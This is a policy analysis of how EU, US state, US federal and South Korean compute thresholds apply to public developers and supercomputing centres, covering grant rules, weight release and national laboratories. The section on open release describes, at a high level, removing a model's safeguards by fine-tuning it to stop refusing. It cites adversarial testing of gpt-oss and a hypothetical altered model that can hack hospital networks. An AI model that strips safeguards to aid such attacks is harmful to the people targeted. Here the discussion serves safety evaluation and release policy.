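The contract should also specify whether training a systemic-risk model counts as a sensitive workload. EuroHPC JU requires enhanced security, including full alignment with NIS2, for sensitive workloads such as dual-use research and simulations of critical infrastructure. Training a model that may be good at finding software vulnerabilities would arguably qualify, but an operator might not treat it as sensitive unless the contract requires it.

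None of this transfers the provider's legal duty to the operator. If an administrator's mistake exposed the weights, the AI Office would still hold the provider responsible. The provider might be able to recover its losses from a commercial operator, but public centres are unlikely to accept much liability for machine time they give away. A provider that can't get adequate security terms may have to train elsewhere.

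### Who pays for safety evaluations?

Evaluations also use machine time, because testers have to run the model many times. On an existing public machine, this time would normally come out of the project's own allocation, so the team should include evaluation time in its application.

Suppose a project has 7 million H100 GPU-hours, enough for an efficient training run of 10^25 FLOP, and sets aside 5% for evaluations. That 5% is 350,000 GPU-hours, worth €700,000 at an illustrative €2 an hour. More thorough testing can't push a model over the threshold, because compute used for evaluations doesn't count towards it.

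At a Gigafactory, commercial customers would pay for their own evaluations, while public users would rely on the hours that the EU and national governments buy. Member states will manage and allocate the capacity they receive, according to EuroHPC JU, so each could reserve some for testing. Reserving 350,000 hours would use about 1.5% of the yearly development time in the earlier Lot 2 example.

Outside evaluators need access to a Gigafactory as well as machine time. Some of the most experienced are British or American, and they would face the same screening as any other user. The provider should arrange evaluators' access before training, in case the Public Governance Body has to approve it.

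### Safety conditions on very large awards

A committee that allocates public machine time could attach safety conditions to the few awards large enough to cross the threshold. These could apply from 1.4 million H100 GPU-hours, the least that could take a new model past 10^25 FLOP, with a lower limit for projects that build on existing weights. The conditions could work as follows:

1. In its application, the team estimates the total training compute, including that of any inherited weights, and names the future provider.
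2. Before the main run, the team and the centre agree on how to divide the security work. The team also shows that it has notified the Commission, or explains why it doesn't need to.
3. The team reserves part of its machine time for evaluations.
4. The centre releases the last part of the award only after the team has tested a checkpoint from the middle of the run.

Research funders already do something similar. Projects in Horizon Europe may have to meet ethics requirements before they start sensitive work, such as experiments on human tissue.

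The cost would be small compared with a multimillion-hour award, although besides the machine time, a university may have to hire safety testers and security staff. Developers of systemic-risk models have to meet most of these requirements anyway, so the conditions would mainly make them plan for the expense earlier. A project that stays below the threshold would not otherwise have these costs, so the third and fourth conditions should apply only if the team expects to cross it.

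Delay is a stronger objection to the fourth condition. Stopping 4,096 GPUs for a week would leave nearly 700,000 GPU-hours unused if nobody else could take them. A busy public centre can usually give the time to other projects, and the Apertus run survived its two weeks of restricted access. Still, a review without a deadline could leave a team waiting for months. The centre could let training continue while the team tests the checkpoint, and stop the run only if the results are alarming.

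Members of allocation committees can judge whether software will run well on thousands of chips, but few could assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The committees could bring in specialists, as EuroHPC JU plans to do for the Gigafactory bids, with three to six financial experts alongside its technical panel. It would be safer for a committee to check only that the team has a credible plan and has done the tests. The AI Office and independent evaluators should judge the results, since approval from an unqualified committee could give false reassurance.

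Some researchers would object that the conditions threaten academic freedom, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Nobody has a right to millions of free GPU-hours, and committees already reject good projects because computing time is scarce. But a vague safety test could let a committee block research that it finds politically awkward. There is little risk of this in requiring a compute estimate and a security plan, but more in the power to withhold the last part of an award. The team should therefore know in advance the grounds for withholding it, and be able to appeal.

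It would also be difficult to apply the same conditions everywhere. EuroHPC JU and the hosting countries allocate their shares of existing machines separately, so a team could apply wherever the rules were weakest. A hosting entity couldn't solve this by changing its own agreement, because EuroHPC JU (2024) required the Governing Board to approve any deviation in advance when it adopted its model hosting agreements for AI supercomputers. The board could instead add the conditions to the model agreement and to EuroHPC JU's own access rules, but each country would have to adopt them for its national share.

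## Do open-science rules clash with limits on releasing a model?

Open-science rules usually don't clash with limits on releasing a model. Research funders generally require open papers and, with exceptions, open data, but few require developers to publish a model's weights. The rules and limits do clash when a funding call requires open weights and safety tests then show that publishing them would be dangerous. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge requires open weights. A grant can't override the AI Act's safety duties, but a consortium that withheld its weights could still lose some of its funding.

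### What research funders require

Horizon Europe's standard grant agreement, the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2021), was last updated in June 2026. It requires immediate free access to peer-reviewed papers, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Researchers must also deposit their data in a trusted repository and give open access to the data under the principle "as open as possible as closed as necessary".

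Grant recipients may keep data closed to protect legitimate interests, such as commercial plans, or because of other constraints, such as the EU's competitive interests or their own obligations under the grant. They must justify this in the project's data management plan. The European Research Executive Agency's *Open science in Horizon Europe* gives protecting personal data as an example. Danger to the public is not among the listed grounds, but the grant agreement introduces them with "in particular", so other grounds should also be allowed.

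Model weights probably fall outside the data rules. The *Open Science Horizon Europe quick guide* (2022) lists models, software and algorithms as outputs for which open access is only recommended. Even if weights counted as research data, because they are a file of numbers that the project produced, the exceptions for data would apply to them too.

Researchers must also disseminate their results as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests. Weights are a result, but a technical report about the model would probably satisfy this duty. Researchers who publish a paper must tell readers about any tools or outputs needed to check its conclusions. This requires them to provide information about the weights, but not to release them.

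Academic teams with free computing time on EuroHPC machines are generally expected to publish their findings and submit a final report. That does not oblige them to release a model, and start-ups using the AI Factories can generally keep their models private.

Individual calls can go further. According to CORDIS, winners of the earlier Large AI Grand Challenge could either release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is stricter, since Cineca lists open weights and open architecture among the challenge's conditions. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) expects "open models" that public authorities, scientists and businesses can all use.

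The US Department of Energy's 2023 public access plan covers peer-reviewed papers and the data needed to validate and replicate their findings. It follows a 2022 White House memorandum directing federal agencies to end delays in free access. Under the plan, researchers can limit data sharing for legal, ethical or security reasons. The plan has no general requirement to publish model weights, though a scientist trying to replicate a paper about a model's behaviour might reasonably ask for them.

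### What changes at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act allows developers to publish the weights of a model above the systemic-risk threshold, but they lose an exemption that makes open release cheaper. Below the threshold, the provider of a qualifying open-source model does not have to:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities
- prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems
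- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it

The first two matter most to a European university. All providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because an open licence reveals little about either, according to the European Commission. Apertus is probably below the threshold, so it could still qualify for the exemption. A provider above the threshold could presumably regain it by persuading the Commission that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class.

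The duty to reduce systemic risks is the larger change, because it may limit how a provider can release the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists staged access as one possible safety measure. A provider might first offer the model to vetted users through a programming interface, and withhold the weights until it has seen how they use the model. A signatory that finds the risks unacceptable under its own safety framework must not release the model until it has reduced them.

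An open release also rules out some of the usual safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, block abusive users and correct a fault for everyone at once. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Before an open release, testers therefore also need to test versions of the model that they have modified in this way. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, fine-tuning a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

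### Which licences count as open source

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must also publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The European Commission rejects licences that:

- permit only research or non-commercial use
- prohibit redistribution
- require a further licence once a product has more than a set number of users
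- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The non-commercial licence in the Large AI Grand Challenge would not count as open source under these rules, although the competition's organisers described it that way. A winner that used it could meet the competition's requirements and still have to provide the full documentation under the AI Act.

A model also loses the exemption if users must pay for access or if the only site that hosts it shows advertisements. A university consortium could not keep the exemption if it gave academics free access but charged companies. It could sell optional support or extra tools, which might help pay for maintenance after the grant ends.

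The Commission allows some safety restrictions. Developers may verify users' identities before a download, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. They must use any personal data they collect only for the model's security, or the Commission will treat collecting it as a form of payment.

A licence may also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restriction must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria. A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons should qualify, but a ban on all biological research would be much harder to defend. The Commission's guidelines are not entirely consistent here, because another paragraph permits no restrictions on use beyond requiring users to credit the developer and share the model on similar terms. The passage on safety is more specific,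 so a developer can probably rely on it.

These measures give limited protection. An open-source licence must let verified users pass the model on to others, who may not have been verified. The developer can require later versions to carry the same safety terms, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

The open-source exemption is unavailable for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the provider could choose research-only terms as a safety measure without taking on extra documentation duties. A grant that promised an open-source model would be an obstacle.

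### A dangerous test result before a promised release

Suppose a Horizon Europe consortium trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP under a call that requires open weights. Before release, testers fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards. They find that the altered copy can break into poorly protected hospital networks with little human help, which no openly available model can do.

The consortium first needs to establish whether its promise of open weights comes from its own project description or from the funding call. If it volunteered the promise, it can ask the funder to amend the description. A condition in the call is harder to avoid. The European Commission's standard agreement requires partners to comply with any extra dissemination or open-science obligations in the call, and the clauses containing this requirement do not repeat the exceptions for data.

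The consortium's best argument is that the general limits on dissemination, including security rules and legitimate interests, also apply to the extra obligations. This reading is sensible, but the wording does not settle it. The consortium could add that a funding condition cannot authorise anyone to break EU law. That argument works only if publishing the weights would breach the AI Act, so the consortium needs to show that no weaker measure would reduce the risk enough.

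Several parties would have a say:

- **The provider**, usually the coordinator, decides whether it can release the model and still meet its safety duties.
- **The other partners** normally get 15 days' notice before one of them disseminates results. A partner can object if the release would significantly harm its legitimate interests, and the release must then wait until the partners have taken steps to protect those interests.
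- **The funder** decides whether to accept an amendment and whether the consortium has broken the agreement.
- **The Commission**, through its AI Office, can order restrictions on the release.

A partner's objection could delay the model's release, but it must be based on harm to the partner itself. A coordinator facing a fine over the model would have a good case, and a stronger one than a partner worried only about harm to hospitals elsewhere, even though that partner's concern is more serious.

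The funder may reduce a partner's grant for a serious breach, which the agreement says can include failing to comply with the call's conditions. The partner first gets 30 days to respond. Any reduction must be proportionate and is made when the partner leaves the project, at the final payment, or later. For a partner with an accepted EU contribution of €4 million, a 10% reduction would cost €400,000.

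The funder can also suspend payments during a project, even if it only suspects a serious breach, after sending a warning letter and allowing another 30 days for comments. If it suspends the grant itself, it won't reimburse costs from the suspension period. A consortium can request a grant suspension in exceptional circumstances, but it would then have to pay its safety testers from other funds, so an amendment is usually the better choice.

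A consortium that shared its test results with the funder, requested an amendment and offered another form of access would probably keep most or all of its grant, because it would be hard to call that a serious breach. Missing the release date without telling the funder would be riskier. Publishing the weights to protect the grant would also be riskier, because breaching the agreement's ethics or security rules can lead to a reduced grant too, and the Commission could fine the provider.

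Some grants may instead make open release difficult. If a call restricts participation for security reasons, partners need prior approval to license their results to organisations in ineligible countries. An open licence covers the whole world, so it seems to need approval. But the application must describe the licensee in detail, which is impossible if the licensee could be anyone.

EUROPA, the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, could face the situation in the worked example. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* lists compliance with the AI Act alongside open science and broad community access, without ranking them. The prize is computing time, most of which would be used before the final tests, so the organisers would have little left to withdraw.

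Domyn, the company leading EUROPA, promised in June 2026 that the model would be fully open-source and reproducible, according to Marchandon in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. That may be difficult for reasons unrelated to safety. Domyn plans to collect data from governments and other institutions, and some of it may be unsuitable for publication.

### Is openness worth the risk?

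The strongest scientific reason to publish weights is that outsiders can examine the model itself. They can look for hidden biases, repeat published experiments and test safety claims without the developer's permission. If they can only use a hosted version, it may change or disappear before they finish.

Taxpayers also get more from an open model. A hospital or ministry can run it on its own computers, keep sensitive data there and adapt the model to a local language. Domyn's chief executive told Marchandon that companies and governments could do this for free, although they would still have to pay for the hardware.

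Open weights also protect users from losing access, because a government can't switch off copies that people already have on their own machines. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building* (2026) reports that the US government ordered two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide in June 2026, a decision in which European users had no say.

A developer can't recall a dangerous model after openly releasing its weights. Italy banned the app of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights from other sites, as CEPS, a Brussels think tank, points out. If testers discover a hazard a month after an open release, the developer can publish a warning and a safer version but can't make anyone switch.

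If criminals can already download a better model, withholding a public one protects almost nobody and takes away its benefits. A better model will often be available to download when the public one was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP, since commercial developers have trained far larger ones. This is less likely for EUROPA, which the European Commission expects to perform at the forefront of global AI.

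CEPS warns that open models are catching up, citing a gap of 3.3% between the best closed and open models on the Arena leaderboard. That leaderboard ranks models mainly by which answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence of their hacking or biology abilities. A better test would compare the public model with the strongest open models on the dangerous task itself, after removing the safeguards from both.

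The case for restriction is therefore strong when a model adds a serious ability that people can't already get elsewhere. The consortium in the example should withhold its weights. For most public models, which will be well behind the best open ones, the benefits of openness should usually outweigh the added risk.

### Staged release and other middle courses

A provider can share a lot without publishing the weights. The table compares the main options, assuming the provider has promised open weights as part of a grant.

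| Form of release | Can the provider withdraw access? | Open source under the Commission's guidelines? | Fulfils the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with user verification and safety terms | No | Probably, if the restrictions are proportionate | Probably |
| Weights under a research-only licence | Not reliably | No | Doubtful |
| Weights for vetted researchers under contract | Only if nobody leaks them | No | No |
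| Access to a hosted model | Yes | No | No |
| Data and code without weights | No | No | No |
| Staged release ending in open weights | Until the last stage | At the last stage | Yes, but late |

Staged release fits the grant rules best, because Horizon Europe requires dissemination "as soon as feasible" and sets no fixed date. In the hospital example, the consortium could let security teams use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses, then publish the weights once the risk has fallen. Hospitals are slow to fix old systems, so a delay of a few weeks would achieve little.

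CEPS describes a similar approach at Anthropic, which first gave its Mythos model to selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences. It objects that early access went to large companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking for it. A public consortium could select a wider range of organisations, including hospitals, small software firms and national security agencies.

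The European Commission's grant agreement requires funded partners to let EU institutions and agencies use their results free of charge to develop, carry out and monitor EU policies, provided the use is neither commercial nor competitive. ENISA could plausibly rely on this to examine a withheld model. Partners also have rights to use one another's results, including commercially on fair terms, and can generally request access until a year after the project ends. A consortium that withholds its weights from the public may therefore still have to share them among its members, and each copy would need protection.

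Giving weights to vetted researchers supports independent study, but one leak defeats the restriction. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved applicants in early 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. Letting researchers work with the weights on the computing centre's own machines would be safer, because they could examine the model in detail and export their results without taking a copy.

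Publishing the data and code without the weights lets others check how the developer built the model, but few could afford to rebuild it. At 40% utilisation and an illustrative €2 per H100 GPU-hour, repeating the example's training run would cost about €21 million. That would stop most criminals and most universities, but not a hostile government. The consortium would also need to check the data and code for hazards, since a specialised dataset could help somebody give another model the same dangerous ability.

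Funders could avoid much of this trouble by writing calls that require open weights by default but allow a delay or restriction if tests show a serious risk that existing open models do not already pose. The call should name who reviews the evidence, set a deadline for the review and confirm that a justified restriction won't reduce the grant. It should also require an alternative, such as supervised access for researchers, so that a consortium can't use safety as an excuse to keep a commercially valuable model to itself.

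## Do compute thresholds outside the EU apply to public developers?

Some do, depending on how each law defines a developer. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois generally cover private universities and start-ups with public money, but mostly not government agencies. New York also exempts academic AI research at its own universities. South Korea's law expressly includes state bodies. The threshold in all these laws is 10^26 FLOP, and no known public project has come close to it.

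### Who counts as a developer in three American states

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each regulates a "frontier developer", meaning a person who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The laws differ in whom they treat as a person.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has no exemption for universities or government and does not define "person" for its AI rules. A private university such as Stanford is clearly a person, but it is less clear whether a public one is. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), California's supreme court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, but that private operators of charter schools were. A court could likewise decide that the University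 of California is not a person under SB 53, though publishing a safety document would burden it much less than the damages at issue in *Wells*.

SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. A state consortium is due to deliver the design by 1 January 2027, provided the legislature has funded the work. The law does not exempt CalCompute's future users from its safety rules.

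New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the definition of a person lists companies, partnerships and similar bodies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". That wording leaves out state agencies. The act also exempts two groups:

- accredited colleges and universities in New York State, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models
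- Empire AI, a publicly supported computing consortium of New York research institutions, and its associated institute

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such academic exemption. New York's exemption is fairly narrow. A Columbia University laboratory studying its own model would be exempt, but a company founded by the same researchers would not, even if it trained on Empire AI's machines. A private university in Massachusetts whose model operated in New York would not be exempt either.

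Illinois copied New York's definition of a person but not its academic exemption. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the private University of Chicago would be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, but the public University of Illinois probably would not. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but some of its duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

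| Developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private university in the state | Covered | Exempt for academic AI research | Covered |
| State university | Unclear | Exempt for academic AI research; probably outside the law anyway | Probably not covered |
| State agency | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up with public funding | Covered | Covered | Covered |

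An agency's exclusion does not extend to a company it commissions to train a model. A computing centre that only hosts other people's models is not a frontier developer under New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The other two states' definitions also depend on training, so the result should be the same there.

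Under all three laws, sharing a model does not count as deploying it if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Illinois also exempts access given mainly for research. A university could therefore send its weights to another laboratory for testing without first publishing the report that a general release requires.

### A $500 million revenue test for a developer with no sales

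The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York and Illinois also require them to register. From 2028 Illinois will require a published framework and a yearly independent audit.

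Suppose a government gives a new non-profit institute 70 million H100 GPU-hours, enough for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The time would be worth $140 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. The institute gives its model away and sells nothing. Even if accountants counted the free machine time as income, the institute's total would be far below $500 million, so it would be exempt from the framework, risk report and audit requirements.

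The institute would still have some duties in all three states if it counted as a frontier developer. Before releasing the model, it would have to publish a short report giving the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. But state attorneys general can seek the laws' civil penalties only from large developers, so they could not fine the institute for ignoring these duties. The EU's safety duties, by contrast, don't depend on revenue.

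The test has the opposite effect on an established university. It counts all gross revenue, not just revenue from AI, and a private university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million from tuition, patients and research grants. In Illinois, such a university would have the full duties even for a model that earned nothing. So would a start-up the university controls, because the test includes affiliates' revenue. Government revenue would not count this way in New York or Illinois, because an affiliate must be a "person".

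California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings in SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis likewise describes the targets as developers of the most powerful and expensive models. Revenue is a reasonable sign of a company's resources, but a poor one when a government pays for the computing. California may revisit the revenue test, since its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions to cover "well-resourced" developers. A test based on the value of the computing used, whoever paid for it, would cover the institute.

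### Can a state regulate a federal laboratory?

The issue could arise in at least two states with federal machines large enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. California has El Capitan, and Illinois has Aurora and is due to get Solstice.

If the Department of Energy trained the model itself, state law almost certainly would not bind the department. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court has held that states may not tax or control the federal government's operations, a principle called intergovernmental immunity. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that a state could not require a postal driver to have a state licence while delivering the mail. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities obtain state pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly consented. No federal statute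 gives that consent for state AI safety laws.

But private organisations run most of the department's laboratories under contract, and their legal position is less certain. Argonne's contractor is UChicago Argonne LLC, which the University of Chicago controls. Illinois's definition of a person includes limited liability companies, so the contractor appears to be covered. It would also be a large developer if the university's revenue were included.

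The best case for the states is *North Dakota v. United States* (1990). Under its leading opinion, a state rule is invalid if it regulates the federal government directly or discriminates against the government or those who deal with it. The three AI laws apply the same rules to contractors as to other private developers, so they do not seem to discriminate. A Washington State law failed the discrimination test in *United States v. Washington* (2022) because it made compensation claims easier only for people who worked for federal contractors at the Hanford nuclear site.

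*Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) gives contractors a good argument against direct state regulation. The case concerned a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio that the US Department of Energy owned and a private company operated. The Supreme Court said that a federally owned facility carrying out a federal function is protected from direct state regulation even when a contractor operates it. Ohio could apply its workplace injury rules only because Congress had authorised them. In *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down a California law on cleaning up a former nuclear research site because it dictated how a contractor did work for the department.

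The outcome may therefore depend on the particular duty. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles the driver's licence requirement in *Johnson*, so a contractor doing federal work would have a strong defence. A rule against punishing whistleblowers interferes less with the government's work and would be easier to enforce. A company that trained its own commercial model on its share of a laboratory's machine would have little claim to immunity.

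SB 53 avoids some of this conflict because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The department could use that clause to keep a sensitive model's details out of public reports. New York's and Illinois's acts have no such clause. All three laws define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", but this does not exempt a contractor from every duty. No court appears to have decided how immunity applies to an AI safety law.

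### From Executive Order 14110 to the FRONTIER Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the source of the 10^26 threshold, directed the Commerce Department to require "companies" developing models above that threshold to report on their security and the results of safety tests. The word "companies" did not clearly cover universities or national laboratories. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23, which public supercomputers could easily have reached.

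The order's rule for computing clusters was broader, covering any organisation with a cluster that had a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 FLOP/s and fast internal connections. Aurora and El Capitan have only about half that peak speed at 16-bit precision. Solstice with Blackwell chips would have about two and a half times the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting by a wide range of American organisations, including private universities. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became final, so no general federal reporting duty now starts at 10^26 FLOP.

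The main attempt to create a US federal compute threshold is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model above 10^26 operations. (The text prints "10✖26", an obvious slip.) The definition has no exception for universities or public bodies. A university that released such a model nationwide would almost certainly qualify. It is doubtful that a federal agency would, because courts usually expect clearer words before they let a law penalise the government itself.

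The bill defines a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Spending includes only amounts "paid or incurred", so free machine time would not count. The institute in the earlier example would again avoid the large-developer duties, and so would most universities, however high their revenue.

Even so, the bill could affect a small public developer more than the state laws do. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day are not limited to large developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

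LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The original version would have blocked the main duties in the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would instead let states keep stricter rules. The full text was still unpublished ten days later. Under that approach, New York's universities could be exempt from the state law and still have federal duties.

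Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several rival proposals, including a bill to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new safety agency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December.

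The administration has also opposed state regulation of AI. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A Utah bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not cover public developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump, promising internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no university or national laboratory signed. Nvidia is Argonne's partner on Solstice, but its signature would not make Argonne a party to the accord.

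### South Korea subsidises the models it may regulate

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires an "AI business operator" to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report its results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act's implementing decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. It also includes criteria for whether the model uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives or basic rights, so reaching the compute threshold may not be enough by itself to trigger the duties.

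The act's definition of an operator includes state bodies as well as companies, organisations and individuals, so it could cover a national research institute that developed a model and supplied it to others. However, the operator must be doing business related to the AI industry. As with the EU's "commercial activity", this leaves open whether free academic releases count. The act also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security.

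For now, the government is pursuing a national model mainly through private companies. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams for its sovereign model programme, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI after the first evaluation in January 2026 and later added Motif Technologies. The support includes GPUs for teams that need them, initially about 500 Nvidia B200s per team, with plans for around 1,000. The company leading a team would normally be the operator, and the subsidy does not exempt it from an operator's obligations.

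These allocations are too small to cross South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP soon. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 B200s would need about three years to reach it. LG's first model for the programme, K-EXAONE, has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.5% of the threshold.

The government could change this by concentrating its chips on one training run. About 13,000 B200s, roughly a quarter of the 50,000 GPUs in the plan it announced with Nvidia, would reach 10^26 FLOP in three months. The ministry would then be enforcing the act's duties on a developer whose training run it had paid for. For a large company, losing access to the GPUs would be a much stronger sanction than the fines, which the act caps at 30 million won (about $20,000) and the ministry promised not to impose for at least the first year.

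A Korean team could face duties under the EU AI Act much earlier. Training on 1,000 B200s, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about four months, and the Act would apply if it placed the model on the EU market.

### The laws compared

| Law or commitment | Compute line | Who is bound | Are public developers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | More than 10^26 | Any "person" who trains the model; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Private universities and funded start-ups are; public universities are uncertain; federal agencies are immune |
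| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Nongovernmental persons; same revenue test | Funded start-ups are; agencies, Empire AI and academic research at New York universities are not |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Nongovernmental persons; same revenue test | Private universities and funded start-ups are; public bodies probably are not |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Companies; a wider group for large clusters | Doubtful for models, broader for clusters |
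| FRONTIER Act, pending | More than 10^26 | Any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce | Universities and funded start-ups would be; federal agencies are doubtful |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Six companies, voluntarily | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force | 10^26, with other criteria | AI business operators, including state bodies | Yes, if their work counts as AI business; solely military or security uses are exempt |

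## Could US national laboratories become frontier-scale developers?

The laboratories have machines that could train a model past 10^25 FLOP within weeks, but no laboratory is known to have done so. The best-documented language model that a laboratory has trained from scratch used less than 1% of that compute. The Department of Energy currently relies on companies to train larger models, while its scientists supply data and tests. A laboratory could probably train a model at 10^25 FLOP if the department made it a priority, but it is unlikely to match the leading companies.

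### Who runs a national laboratory?

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories and runs one of them, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with its own staff. At each of the others, a management and operating contractor employs the staff and runs the site. The department generally owns the facilities, sets the main programmes and pays the contractor's costs, usually plus a fee. For example, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, and UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle, runs Oak Ridge.

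The contractor must follow ordinary law, its contract, and the departmental directives listed in that contract, on matters such as cybersecurity and foreign visitors. The department can change the list without the contractor's consent, so it could impose a safety rule for large training runs without new legislation from Congress.

If a contractor performs badly, the department can cut its fee or decline to extend the contract. It can also fine contractors for breaking rules on nuclear safety or classified information, but it has no comparable power for AI safety.

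### Which party would be the developer?

A laboratory is usually not a separate legal entity. If Argonne's researchers train a model, the legal entity training it is the contractor, UChicago Argonne LLC. The contractor is therefore most naturally the developer under any law that defines a developer as whoever trains the model. Under the EU's definition, the Department of Energy could be the provider instead if it had the contractor develop the model and then released it under its own name.

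Companies often work with laboratories under cooperative research and development agreements, in which the laboratory contributes staff, equipment or machine time and the company contributes its own people or money. These agreements divide ownership and liability, but they can't change whom a law treats as the developer. In Genesis Mission projects, teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

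Oracle's cloud service is due to host Solstice, the largest planned system at Argonne, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy department launches 'Genesis Mission' to transform American science and innovation*. Nvidia or Oracle would become a developer by training its own model on Solstice, but not by supplying the machine.

### AuroraGPT and ModCon

AuroraGPT, named after Argonne's supercomputer, is the best-known attempt by a laboratory to train a language model from scratch. One early report, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, described a model with a trillion parameters, although the team was then testing its training on only 64 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes.

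The model the team later trained was much smaller. Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT* describes a version trained on Aurora called AuroraGPT-7B-2T, a name that indicates 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model. At 40% utilisation, the whole of Aurora could do the same computation in little more than an hour.

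Argonne also plans models with 400 billion parameters or more. Training a dense model of that size on the same 2 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's systemic-risk threshold. AuroraGPT was still an internal project in September 2025, funded from Argonne's exploratory research budget (Thakur, 2025, *AuroraGPT*). No larger version seems to have come out since.

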